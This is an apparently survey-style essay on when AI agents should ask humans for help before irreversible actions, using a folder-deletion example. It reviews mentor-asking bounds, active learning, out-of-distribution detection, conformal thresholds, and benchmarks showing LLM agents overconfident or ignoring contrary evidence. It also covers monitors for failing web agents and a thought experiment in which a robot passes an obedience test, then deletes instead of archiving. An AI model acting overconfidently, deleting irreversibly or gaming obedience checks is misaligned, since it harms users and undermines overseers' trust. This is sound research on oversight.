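An agent with nobody to ask can learn only by trying things. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, show why this can be hopeless with a problem called Heaven or Hell. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent doesn't know which is which, and it can't go back after choosing. If it tries an untested action, it might end up in Hell, but if it avoids that action, it might miss Heaven.

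Most theories of learning avoid the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake. Some do this less openly, by comparing the agent only with the best policy from the agent's current state. By that measure, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, because every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and a mentor in the same place and compare their total rewards. If each step yields 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, an agent that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of almost 1 per step.

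### Knowledge that carries over

A mentor can show the agent what is safe without the agent having to try it. But an agent in the real world never sees exactly the same situation twice, so it also needs to apply what it learns in one case to others. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can do this between similar cases, which they call local generalisation:

$$|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))| \;\leq\; L\,\|s-s'\|$$

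Here $s$ and $s'$ are two situations, and $\|s-s'\|$ is the distance between them. The mentor's action in $s$ is $\pi^m(s)$, and $\mu(s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ avoids irreparable harm in $s$. The number $L$ limits how quickly the risk can change.

Suppose the agent measures the distance between two folders as the difference in days since their last backups, and $L$ is 0.01. If the mentor has deleted a folder last backed up three days ago, then deleting a folder last backed up five days ago is at most 2 percentage points riskier than whatever the mentor would have done with the second folder.

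Local generalisation alone isn't enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own right action. Knowing the right action in one section reveals nothing about the right action in the others.

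Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the wrong action carries an average catastrophe risk of one in 40,000. An agent that takes a million steps but asks only 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. If half of its guesses are wrong, it acts wrongly about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

The agent therefore also needs a set of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. If the set leaves out the mentor's policy, the agent may keep disagreeing with the mentor no matter how many questions it asks. The pessimistic agent described earlier also needed the mentor's true policy on its list.

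### How the agent decides to ask

The 2025 algorithm begins by giving equal weight to each of a finite number of policies that approximate the full set. At each step, the agent does the following:

- It draws a provisional action at random, with policies that have more weight having more influence.
- It searches the unfamiliar cases it has already asked about for the nearest one in which the mentor took that same action.
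- If that case is more than a distance $\varepsilon$ away, or there isn't one, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do and stores the case.
- Otherwise it carries out its provisional action.
- On a random share of steps, familiar or not, it also uses the mentor's answer to reduce the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.

Suppose the agent is certain that every folder has a backup and is about to delete one that is missing from the backup log. The agent asks if the mentor has never deleted a folder like that. It would ask even if the mentor had chosen to keep a hundred similar folders, because it looks only at cases in which the mentor deleted something.

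The agent doesn't need to know about a court order if the mentor does, just as when it asks for approval. But if the mentor doesn't know either, the agent learns to delete the records.

Asking about unfamiliar cases limits the damage from each mistake. When the agent acts alone, the mentor has taken the same action in a case no more than $\varepsilon$ away, so the agent adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk on that step. Asking at random limits the number of mistakes. If the agent asks $k$ random questions over $T$ steps, the number of times it disagrees with the mentor grows no faster than $(T/k)\log k$. Multiplying the two limits gives a bound on the total added risk.

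The agent observes only what the mentor does, never the risk itself, so its behaviour doesn't depend on which harms are possible. The same guarantee therefore covers every harm that satisfies local generalisation, including harms nobody has named.

### The price of extra dimensions

Plaut and colleagues prove that both regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than time. If $n$ numbers describe each situation, both grow roughly like

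$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

The average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks therefore both fall towards zero, but very slowly when $n$ is large, as the table shows. Rewards run from 0 to 1 per step, and the figures omit constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing each situation | Regret bound after a million steps | Regret per step | Regret per step after a billion steps |
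|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 320,000 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 530,000 | 0.53 | 0.39 |

The bound on questions has the same exponent, but it also grows with the $n$th power of the largest distance between any two situations the agent meets. If that distance is 2, the extra factor is 2 in one dimension and 1,024 in ten. In ten dimensions, the bound for a million steps exceeds a million questions, so it doesn't rule out asking at every step.

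The cause is the number of examples needed to cover a space. If examples are spaced 0.1 apart, it takes about ten to cover a line of length 1 and about ten billion to cover a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of past cases to start with, so it doesn't have to cover the whole space by asking.

The 2025 algorithm asks fewer questions than the one Plaut and colleagues described in 2024. In one dimension, over a million steps, the older bound allows on the order of 100,000 questions and the newer one allows 32,000. But the newer bound on the total added risk of catastrophe is higher, at about 0.03 instead of 0.01, again leaving out constants and logarithms.

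### When the measure of similarity is wrong

The guarantee depends on cases that look similar to the agent having similar risks. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, a system that compares spots only by width will treat two very different cases as nearly identical. They reply that a better description of the X-rays would place the two spots far apart, but someone has to know about the jump to design that description.

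Local generalisation can still hold in such a case if $L$ is large enough. If the mentor's action for the smaller spot is 20 percentage points riskier for the larger one, $L$ must be at least 2 per millimetre. A larger $L$ weakens the guarantee in proportion, but it doesn't make the agent ask more often, because the agent sets $\varepsilon$ without knowing $L$.

Asking by novelty can fail completely if the agent's description of a situation omits something relevant. Suppose the agent compares folders only by size and age, and the mentor has deleted many small, old ones. A small, old folder with no backup then looks entirely familiar, so the agent deletes it without asking. The theorem excludes this case because it assumes that the agent sees everything that matters to the mentor's choice.

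A designer could add more features, such as backup status, owner and file type. Each one might reveal a danger, but it also adds another way for cases to differ, so the agent may need to ask far more questions before anything looks familiar. If the designer includes the folder's colour, the agent will ask about a blue folder even after learning about an otherwise identical green one.

Plaut and colleagues say that measuring these distances perfectly is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, which nobody knows how to build.

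### Random questions

Asking at random doesn't require any measure of similarity. Suppose an agent is certain that every folder it deletes is backed up, but a program makes it ask the user before deleting a random 1% of them. If 5% of the folders are actually the only copy, one folder in 2,000 is both an only copy and chosen for a question. On average, the agent goes through about 2,000 folders before an answer reveals the problem, and by then it has deleted 99 only copies.

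| Share of folders checked | Folders until the first revealing answer | Only copies deleted by then | Questions asked by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 99 | 20 |
| 10% | 200 | 9 | 20 |
| 50% | 40 | 1 | 20 |
| 100% | 20 | 0 | 20 |

These figures are averages. With a 1% check, there is still a 37% chance of getting no revealing answer in the first 2,000 folders. The average number of questions is the same in every row because one question in 20 finds an only copy, no matter how often the program asks. Checking less often only makes the agent delete more folders between questions. With the higher stakes, the 99 deletions lose 99,000 points, while the 20 questions lose 20. The program should therefore check often at first and less often only after the answers show that the agent is usually right.

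One question can also cover many folders. Balcan and Hanneke (2011), in *Robust Interactive Learning*, study learners that show an expert a set of cases and ask for one example of a given kind, if there is one. They point out that a person can find a house among a hundred small pictures much faster than label every picture. The agent could likewise list 100 folders it plans to delete and ask the user to point out any that has no other copy. If 5% of folders have no other copy, the list has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one of them. But this works only if the user can recognise such a folder at a glance.

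### Keeping an honest count

The answers also have to change what the agent does. An agent that gives the danger zero probability will explain away every warning, so something other than its Bayesian beliefs has to keep count. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, use a weighted count of each hypothesis's errors:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{Q_i}{P_i}\,\mathbf{1}[h(x_i)\neq y_i]$$

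Here $P_i$ is the probability of asking about case $i$, and $Q_i$ is 1 if the learner asked and 0 if it didn't. The last term is 1 if hypothesis $h$ gives the wrong answer for the case and 0 otherwise. An answer that the learner had a 1% chance of requesting counts 100 times, to stand in for similar cases it didn't ask about.

If the program checks 100 folders out of 10,000 and finds five only copies, those five represent an estimated 500 among all the folders. The hypothesis that every folder has a backup then has an estimated error rate of 5%, give or take about two percentage points. The estimate is right on average as long as every case has some chance of being asked about. The same answers can also be used to test hypotheses that the learner wasn't considering when it collected them.

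An older approach is to ask only about cases on which the remaining hypotheses disagree. *Activized Learning* (2011) credits the first real progress with imperfect hypotheses to a 2006 algorithm, A², which works this way. Beygelzimer and colleagues object that a single mishap, such as an error in the model, can make such a learner permanently discard its best hypothesis. The answers it collects are also a biased sample, so a different learner can't freely reuse them.

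Their own algorithm varies the chance of asking. The learner finds the hypothesis with the lowest estimated error, then the one with the lowest estimated error among those that give a different answer for the current case. If the two errors are about equal, it asks. The larger the difference, the less likely it is to ask, but the chance never reaches zero.

This still requires a hypothesis that disagrees, and Beygelzimer and colleagues assume that every case has one. If all the agent's hypotheses imply that a folder is backed up, the algorithm has nothing to compare and can't set a probability. Checking at random with a fixed probability doesn't require the hypotheses to disagree.

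### Learning when no hypothesis is perfect

Active learning studies learners that choose which cases to ask about. An agnostic learner doesn't assume any of its hypotheses is perfect, and tries only to do almost as well as the best of them. Balcan and Hanneke note that the agnostic setting covers misspecified models as well as random noise.

An agent can learn from very few questions if one of its hypotheses is exactly right. Suppose the company started its backups on some date, and every folder older than that is an only copy. An agent that knows this pattern but not the date can ask about a folder dated midway through the possible range, rule out half of the possible dates, and repeat. Seven questions bring its error rate below 1%. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, uses this kind of search to show that an active learner can reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$ with about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$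 answers, while one that learns from random cases needs about $1/\varepsilon$.

Now suppose that even the best hypothesis is wrong in a share $\nu$ of cases, and the learner wants an error rate of at most $\nu+\varepsilon$. Balcan and Hanneke cite a 2009 proof that, in the worst case, any active learner needs a number of answers of order

$$d\,\frac{\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $d$ measures how varied the hypotheses are. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2014), in *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning*, give an algorithm for which this is the main term in one well-studied setting, where straight boundaries separate the cases and the data are spread out fairly evenly. The table compares how the numbers grow when $\nu$ is 0.1, leaving out $d$ and other factors.

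| ε | A perfect hypothesis exists: ln(1/ε) | Best hypothesis errs 10% of the time: ν²/ε² | Same, but learning from random cases: (ν+ε)/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 10,000 | 101,000 |

The worst case in the proof shows why the agent needs the extra questions. With $\nu$ at 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, 76% of cases are easy, and the other 24% belong to several rare types. In the server example, either 58% or 42% of the folders of each rare type are only copies, and the agent has to find out which percentage is correct. It needs nearly 100 answers about a type to be 95% sure, and those answers don't help with the other types.

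After all these questions, the agent may still be wrong about 11% of folders, because more answers help the learner find the best hypothesis it already has but don't give it a better one. The error rate also counts every mistake equally, although deleting the only copy of something is far worse than keeping a folder unnecessarily.

*Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) sums up earlier work as showing that active learning, which chooses its questions, can't do much better than passive learning once nothing is assumed about the answers. But Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, proved that it always helps. For every set of hypotheses, the main term in the number of answers needed is smaller than for passive learning by a factor proportional to $\nu$, the error rate of the best hypothesis. Earlier general bounds contained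 another factor that could cancel this advantage. If the best hypothesis errs 10% of the time, active learning needs roughly a tenth as many answers, as in the middle row of the table, but the number still grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$.

A folder either has another copy or doesn't, so asking twice should give the same answer. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) suggests that active learning may have a significant advantage when answers are fixed in this way, but leaves the general question open. Serving several groups at once may be harder. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) discusses an earlier bound with an extra term of order $k/\varepsilon^2$ for $k$ groups. For five departments and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, $k/\varepsilon^2$ is 50,000.

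Zhu restores the large savings by letting the learner pass on a case, for a slightly smaller penalty than a random guess would incur. A random guess is wrong half the time, so the penalty for passing might be 0.4 of an error. For the rare types of folder, even the best guess is wrong 42% of the time, so the agent does better by passing, and it no longer has to find out which answer is more common.

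This helps when the odds are close to even, but not when the danger is rare. If 5% of folders are the only copy of their contents, calling every folder safe has an error rate of 0.05, far below 0.4, so the agent deletes them all. To make the agent ask about these folders instead, the designer would have to count a lost record as far worse than an unnecessary question.

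## Can an agent's own signals catch errors outside its hypotheses?

An agent that asks questions when a situation seems novel relies on its own measure of similarity, just as a VOI agent relies on its own probabilities. Both rules are self-assessed triggers, which depend only on what the agent observes and computes. A random audit or a fixed company rule is an outside trigger because it prompts a question regardless of what the agent has concluded. Agents would have little need for outside triggers if they could notice every serious error themselves, including errors about possibilities they have never considered.

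### Two servers that look the same

Suppose an agent works on two servers. On one, every folder has a backup copy. On the other, the backups stopped last month, but a faulty program still records them as successful. The agent sees the same folders and log entries on both servers, and it has the same beliefs about each server.

A self-assessed trigger has the same inputs on both servers, so the agent asks on both or on neither. If the trigger includes a random element, the agent asks with the same probability on both. A more sophisticated calculation can't change this, because it would start from the same inputs.

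This means the agent can't ask on the dangerous server without also asking on the safe one. An agent that always asks, for example, will ask on both.

If the servers look slightly different, the agent can do slightly better. The gap between its chances of asking on each is at most the total variation distance between what it might observe on each:

$$|P_1(\text{ask}) - P_0(\text{ask})| \;\leq\; \mathrm{TV}(O_1, O_0)$$

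Here $O_1$ and $O_0$ are the distributions of everything the agent might observe on the dangerous server and the safe one. Suppose the log has a missing entry for 30% of folders without a backup and 2% of folders with one, and nothing else differs. An agent that asks about every missing entry asks about 30% of the dangerous folders and 2% of the safe ones, and this gap of 28 percentage points is the largest possible. To catch the other 70% of dangerous folders, it would have to ask about folders that look normal, and most of those may be safe.

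*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a related result about classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. If someone has labelled examples from one setting but only unlabelled cases from another, they can't work out how accurate a classifier will be in the new setting without assuming something about how the two differ.

For example, suppose 1% of folders on the old server are copies, and a program flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. On a new server, it flags 45% of all folders. One explanation is that half of the new folders are copies, in which case 18% of the unflagged ones are too. Another is that the new server has more folders of the kind that gets flagged, but flagged and unflagged folders are each as likely to be copies as before, in which case about 0.2% of the unflagged ones are copies. The agent's data fit both explanations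 equally well.

### Checking the model against the data

Many errors do change what the agent sees. The agent can then notice that its model fits badly, even if it has no better model to put in its place. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, recommend a method called a posterior predictive check, following earlier work by the statisticians George Box and Donald Rubin. The statistician fits a model, uses it to simulate many new sets of data, and compares them with the real data. The result is a probability:

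$$p = \Pr\left(T(y^{\text{rep}}) \geq T(y) \mid y\right)$$

Here $y$ is the real data, $y^{\text{rep}}$ is a simulated dataset of the same size, and $T$ is a feature of the data, such as a total. A very small $p$ means the fitted model would almost never produce data as extreme as the real data.

The agent that considers just two rates of only copies, one in 10,000 and one in two, becomes almost certain of the lower rate when it applies Bayes' rule after seeing five only copies among 100 folders. But if it simulates another 100 folders from its updated beliefs, the chance of five or more only copies is about one in 12 billion. The agent can conclude that its model is wrong and stop deleting, even though neither of its hypotheses is near the real rate of 5%.

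Bayes' rule alone could not have led the agent to that conclusion, because it only compares the agent's hypotheses with each other. Gelman and Shalizi compare a statistician using an idealised Bayesian program to an employer who can't fully supervise an employee. The program assigns probability 1 to one of its hypotheses being exactly right. The statistician knows this certainty is unjustified, and so has to check the program's work by other means. A designer could build the same check into an agent as a separate step.

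Gelman and Shalizi describe a study of American elections that started with a model in which income affected voting equally in every state. Graphs of the survey data showed that the model didn't fit. When Gelman's team let the effect vary by state, they found a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. Physicists similarly knew of problems with Newton's theory before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

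A surprising observation doesn't by itself show that an agent's model is wrong. Any exact sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has a probability of less than one in 10³⁰, yet every run of 100 tosses produces one. Someone therefore has to choose a feature of the data that would look different if the model were wrong in a way that matters. For example, the total number of only copies can reveal that the model's overall rate is wrong, but not that they all belong to one department.

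Passing a check may also mean little, because a small sample can easily contain no item that is the only copy, even when such items are dangerously common. Gelman and Shalizi use the philosopher Deborah Mayo's term "severity" for how likely a test is to expose an error if there is one. Statisticians disagree about whether posterior predictive checks miss too many errors.

Gelman and Shalizi expect every model in social science to fail some check once there is enough data, because all of them are approximations. An agent that asked whenever its model failed a check could end up asking all the time, so it needs checks aimed at errors that would change its decision.

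No check can catch the error on the server with the false log, because the data there match the model perfectly. For a check to work, an agent must also collect the relevant data, and it has no reason to do so if its error is attentionally stable.

### Recognising unfamiliar cases

An agent could instead look for individual cases that differ from the ones it learned from. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, and it could flag a strange folder before the agent has deleted anything like it. But *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual detectors measure something other than this difference.

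Some of these detectors measure how uncertain a classifier is between the known categories. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane a cat with high confidence, but have low confidence about a blurry picture of a cat. Other detectors measure how far the classifier's features for a new picture are from those for its training pictures. These detectors fail if the classifier never learned the features that make the new picture different.

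Li and colleagues trained a small classifier on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A feature-based detector compared random pictures of dogs with random pictures of the familiar kinds, and rated the dog as more unusual only 53.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The classifier had never needed to tell cats from dogs. In tests with larger classifiers, removing irrelevant features improved a detector's score by more than ten percentage points on average. But the features that helped it spot one kind of unfamiliar picture made it worse at spotting others, so a designer would have to know in advance which kind to expect.

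Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend a 2022 paper on whether a detector can learn this task from familiar examples alone. They count the task as learnable if, with enough examples, the detector's error approaches the lowest that any of its available rules could achieve. A necessary condition is

$$\inf_{h} R^{\alpha}(h) \;=\; (1-\alpha)\,\inf_{h} R^{\text{in}}(h) \;+\; \alpha\,\inf_{h} R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

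Here $h$ is a rule for classifying cases, $R^{\text{in}}$ and $R^{\text{out}}$ are its error rates on familiar and novel cases, and $R^{\alpha}$ is its overall error rate when a share $\alpha$ of cases are novel. The condition requires rules that come close to the lowest possible error on both kinds of case at once.

Suppose 20% of novel folders look exactly like 20% of familiar ones. A rule that calls every folder familiar makes no mistakes on familiar folders, and a rule that calls every folder novel makes none on novel ones, so the right-hand side is zero. But if half of all folders are novel, every rule gets at least 10% of folders wrong. The best way to classify the lookalikes depends on how common novel folders are, and the familiar examples contain no information about that.

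Detecting novel cases can be unlearnable even if they never look like familiar ones. Fang and colleagues prove that, in this setting and without further restrictions, a standard type of neural network can learn to detect novel cases only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Detection becomes learnable under narrower conditions, such as when novel images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere.

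Labelled mistakes can make it possible to detect errors. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, consider a detector that must determine whether a language model ever produces false statements. The detector has a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. If it is given only true statements, it can't succeed for most such lists, however many statements it receives. If it is also given false statements labelled as false, it eventually succeeds for every list. The labels must come from someone who knows which statements are false.

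### Following orders before trusting the model

A person's orders can also reveal a gap in an agent's model. Suppose an agent thinks a user chooses which folder to delete by size alone, but doesn't know whether the user prefers to delete large folders or small ones. The user chooses among folders of 10, 20 and 30 GB and orders the agent to delete the 20 GB one. Neither preference explains this order, since one would favour the 30 GB folder and the other the 10 GB folder. If the user keeps giving orders like this, something other than size probably matters, such as a court order covering the other two folders. The agent can notice that its model is missing something without having heard of court orders.

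Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, turn this idea into a test. Their robot assumes that the value of an action depends on certain features, and learns from a person's orders how much each feature matters. It begins by obeying $B$ orders. For each order, it estimates the person's preferences from that order alone, and checks whether the order is the best action under that estimate:

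$$\tilde{O}_1 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_{a}\,\hat{\theta}_1(h_i)\cdot\phi_i(a) = o_i\right]$$

Here $o_i$ is the order in round $i$, $\phi_i(a)$ lists the features of action $a$, and $\hat{\theta}_1(h_i)$ is the robot's estimate of how much each feature matters. If the result is close to 1, the robot starts to act on its own estimates, and otherwise it keeps obeying.

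The test relies on the robot using a maximum likelihood estimate, which picks the preferences that make the order most probable. With the right features, such a robot should almost always agree with a single order. A fully Bayesian robot might disagree because of its starting beliefs, and Milli and colleagues don't know of an equally simple test for it.

In simulations, the trial period lasted ten orders. The test improved the robot's performance when its model left out features that mattered to the person, and made no difference when no features were missing. Extra, irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, so a designer who is unsure whether to include a feature should usually include it.

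Carey replied that a robot can pass this test and still be badly wrong. In Carey's example, the robot records a good action and a bad action as the same action. The person always chooses the good one, so the robot appears to predict every choice perfectly. After the trial period, it always carries out the bad one. An agent that recorded both archiving and deleting as "clearing" a folder could watch a user archive hundreds of folders, pass the test, and then start deleting. More orders wouldn't reveal the error, because the agent records both actions as the same one.

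### Thresholds set on outside data

People's answers can also show how much confidence an agent should need before it acts. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model. The model proposes four next steps, the program adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each choice a probability.

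The researchers used a method called conformal prediction to set the threshold. They collected 400 example situations, labelled the right choice in each, and noted the probability that the model had given it. For a target of 85%, the threshold is roughly the probability that 85% of the right choices reach or exceed. In a new situation, the robot keeps every choice that meets the threshold. It acts if exactly one remains, and asks a person if several do. If $C(x)$ is the set of choices it keeps in situation $x$, and $y$ is the right one, then

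$$P(y \in C(x)) \;\geq\; 1-\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the allowed error rate, here 15%.

The guarantee holds no matter how bad the model's probabilities are. If the model often gives the right choice only a 3% probability, the threshold drops to about 3%, more choices meet it, and the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main model with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last two choices on the list, KnowNo still met its 85% target but asked for help in 86% of cases, up from 67%.

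The labelled examples can therefore correct overconfidence that the model couldn't detect by itself. The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the examples and that people answer faithfully. It would no longer apply if the company changed its backup system after staff labelled the examples.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If 5% of folders are only copies, a 95% guarantee would still hold if the agent deleted all of them. A designer could set a separate threshold for only copies, using labelled examples of them. But *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that such thresholds can't be trusted in a new setting without new labels if both the cases and what they mean may have changed. Two settings can produce the same unlabelled cases, so a method that stays reliable in one may have to include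 wrong choices in the other.

Ren and colleagues also tried running the model 20 times with different prompts and using the share of runs that picked each choice as that choice's probability. In some situations, no run picked the right choice, so its probability was zero and asking for more help couldn't recover it.

### Answers the agent has not imagined

An agent that asks the user questions can still miss the danger. A closed question has a fixed set of answers, which the agent chooses from possibilities it has already considered. An agent that asks only "Is this the only copy?" will not learn of a court order to keep the records, because the user would truthfully give the same answer with or without the order. More questions about backups, dates and file types would not reveal the order either.

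KnowNo's fifth choice is "an option not listed here." If the robot presents it, the person can pick it and explain what to do. If none of the choices presented is right, the person can stop the robot. But the person gets this chance only when the robot asks, and it doesn't ask if just one of its own ideas meets the threshold.

The labelled examples can also show how often the agent's list is incomplete. If the fifth choice is correct in 20 of the 400 examples, the model omits the correct action from its list about 5% of the time. The agent could then ask open questions more often, but this helps only if the user knows about the court order and thinks to mention it.

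### How many errors leave traces

How far an agent can rely on its own signals depends on how many real errors leave traces. Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for such traces in 95 failed runs by teams of language-model agents in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). In 72% of the runs, something the agents had seen or written contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on that evidence.

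The 72% may overstate how many errors agents could catch, because a language model did the labelling while looking for the causes of known failures. Wang and colleagues didn't look for similar warning signs in successful runs, so we can't tell how many false alarms an agent would raise by reacting to them. The study also doesn't separate errors about possibilities the agents had never considered from ordinary bad decisions and invented facts.

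In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained simple monitors to recognise failing runs by agents that use websites, and measured the monitors' false alarms. The monitors looked for signs such as repeated clicks and error messages, and for disagreement when the agent chose the same next step ten times. In one run, an agent trying to set a date in January 2030 twice went to the previous month instead of opening the list of years. It later spent 14 steps cycling among the same three parts of the page.

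When Pan and colleagues allowed the monitors to stop up to 20% of successful runs by mistake, the best ones caught about 44% of failing runs on each of two sets of tasks. Using the agents' stated confidence caught only 14% on one set and 23% on the other. Some failures therefore show up in what an agent does but not in its stated confidence. The failures the monitors missed may also have left traces that a better monitor could use.

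An experiment to settle the question would have to include both good and bad decisions. Before each decision, the agent would write down its hypotheses and their probabilities, and a program would save everything the agent had seen. People with access to the facts would then check a random sample of decisions, including those the agent was certain about. Their checks would identify the errors where the agent's hypotheses left out the truth or gave it almost no probability.

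The researchers would match each of these errors with a correct decision of the same kind, and ask reviewers to judge each record without knowing whether it was an error. If the reviewers were right 65% of the time, a trigger that copied their judgements would ask about errors 30 percentage points more often than about correct decisions. If neither reviewers nor trained monitors could do better than 50%, the records would probably contain no usable trace of the errors. The agent could then catch them only by asking about correct decisions just as often.

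The experiment should also distinguish evidence the agent overlooked from evidence it never had. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, sorts its cases by the least information needed to see the problem: the user's request alone, the request plus knowledge of the available tools, or something the agent finds only after it starts work. A court order known only to the legal department would need another category.

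If one decision in 100 contained an error of this kind, people running the experiment would have to check about 10,000 decisions to find 100 errors. A sample of 100 errors would be enough to estimate what share leave traces, to within about ten percentage points.

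## What language-model agents do when they are confidently wrong

Studies published since late 2025 have carried out parts of such an experiment. They measure how often language models predict success on tasks they then fail, and how often the models ask for help when a task leaves out something they need. Unlike the systems by Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, most of these models don't calculate VOI explicitly. But they still have to choose between going ahead and stopping, and overestimating their chance of success makes going ahead look better than it is.

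### Expecting to succeed

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real problems in large software projects. One copy of a model wrote the code, and a second copy read the code and estimated the chance that it solved the problem.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
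|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all the models and ways of asking, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

An agent that used these estimates to decide whether to ask a question would often not ask. Suppose requesting a human review deducts 3 points from the agent's score but catches any faulty code, which would otherwise deduct 10. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate implies a 27% chance of a fault, so the agent would value the review at 2.7 points and go ahead without it. The actual success rate implies a 65% chance of a fault, which makes the review worth 6.5 points.

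Comparing several models and asking a person when they disagree may miss many of these errors, because the models can all be wrong in the same way. Kaddour and colleagues found that, before any code existed, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. The models came from three different companies, so separate training had not stopped them from making the same errors. When they instead reviewed finished code with instructions to look for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct.

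### Reasonable decisions from optimistic estimates

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested what models do with such estimates. The researchers offered each model nine programming contracts, which it could accept or decline. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one lost $1. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing on average, while a model that knew which tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per contract offered.

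For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and either accepted or declined. Barkan and colleagues then found the confidence threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones, allowing it to vary with the model's winnings so far. This threshold correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. The models were somewhat cautious and required better than even odds before accepting. Their choices were roughly what decision theory recommends for someone who holds those estimates and dislikes risk.

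But the models overestimated their chances of success. If a model puts its chance of success at 80%, it expects to gain 60 cents from a contract. If the real chance is 30%, it loses 40 cents on average. This is a measured example of the flaw in VOI, because the model weighs gains against losses sensibly but uses a probability that understates the risk of failure. A better decision rule would not have helped much, because the models already turned their estimates into decisions well.

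The experiment is limited as evidence about asking questions. The models could only accept or decline, so nobody measured how they would have valued a question. They also gave the estimate and the decision in the same reply, so some may have picked the decision to match the number they had just written.

Experience helped some models more than others. Each model saw the results of its earlier contracts and a reminder that past failures were a sign of overconfidence. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed and earned roughly nothing. Every model still estimated its average chance of success at above 50%, despite failing half the time. Sonnet 3.5 became hardly any better at telling which tasks it could solve, and earned more mainly by turning down more work.

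### Asking when a task leaves something out

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) let agents ask questions. The benchmark, which the data company Scale AI published in April 2026, has 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing SQL database queries. In each task, people removed or made vague three to five details that the agent needed. For example, one request asked for a count of "quick" pit stops in a racing database without defining "quick".

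The agent couldn't guess these details or look them up, but it could ask for them. Another language model checked each question against the list of gaps and supplied the missing detail if the question was about one of them. Trinh and colleagues gave each agent three attempts at a task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Model and type of task | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that matched a gap |
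|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, SQL | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4, SQL | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQL | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SQL | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
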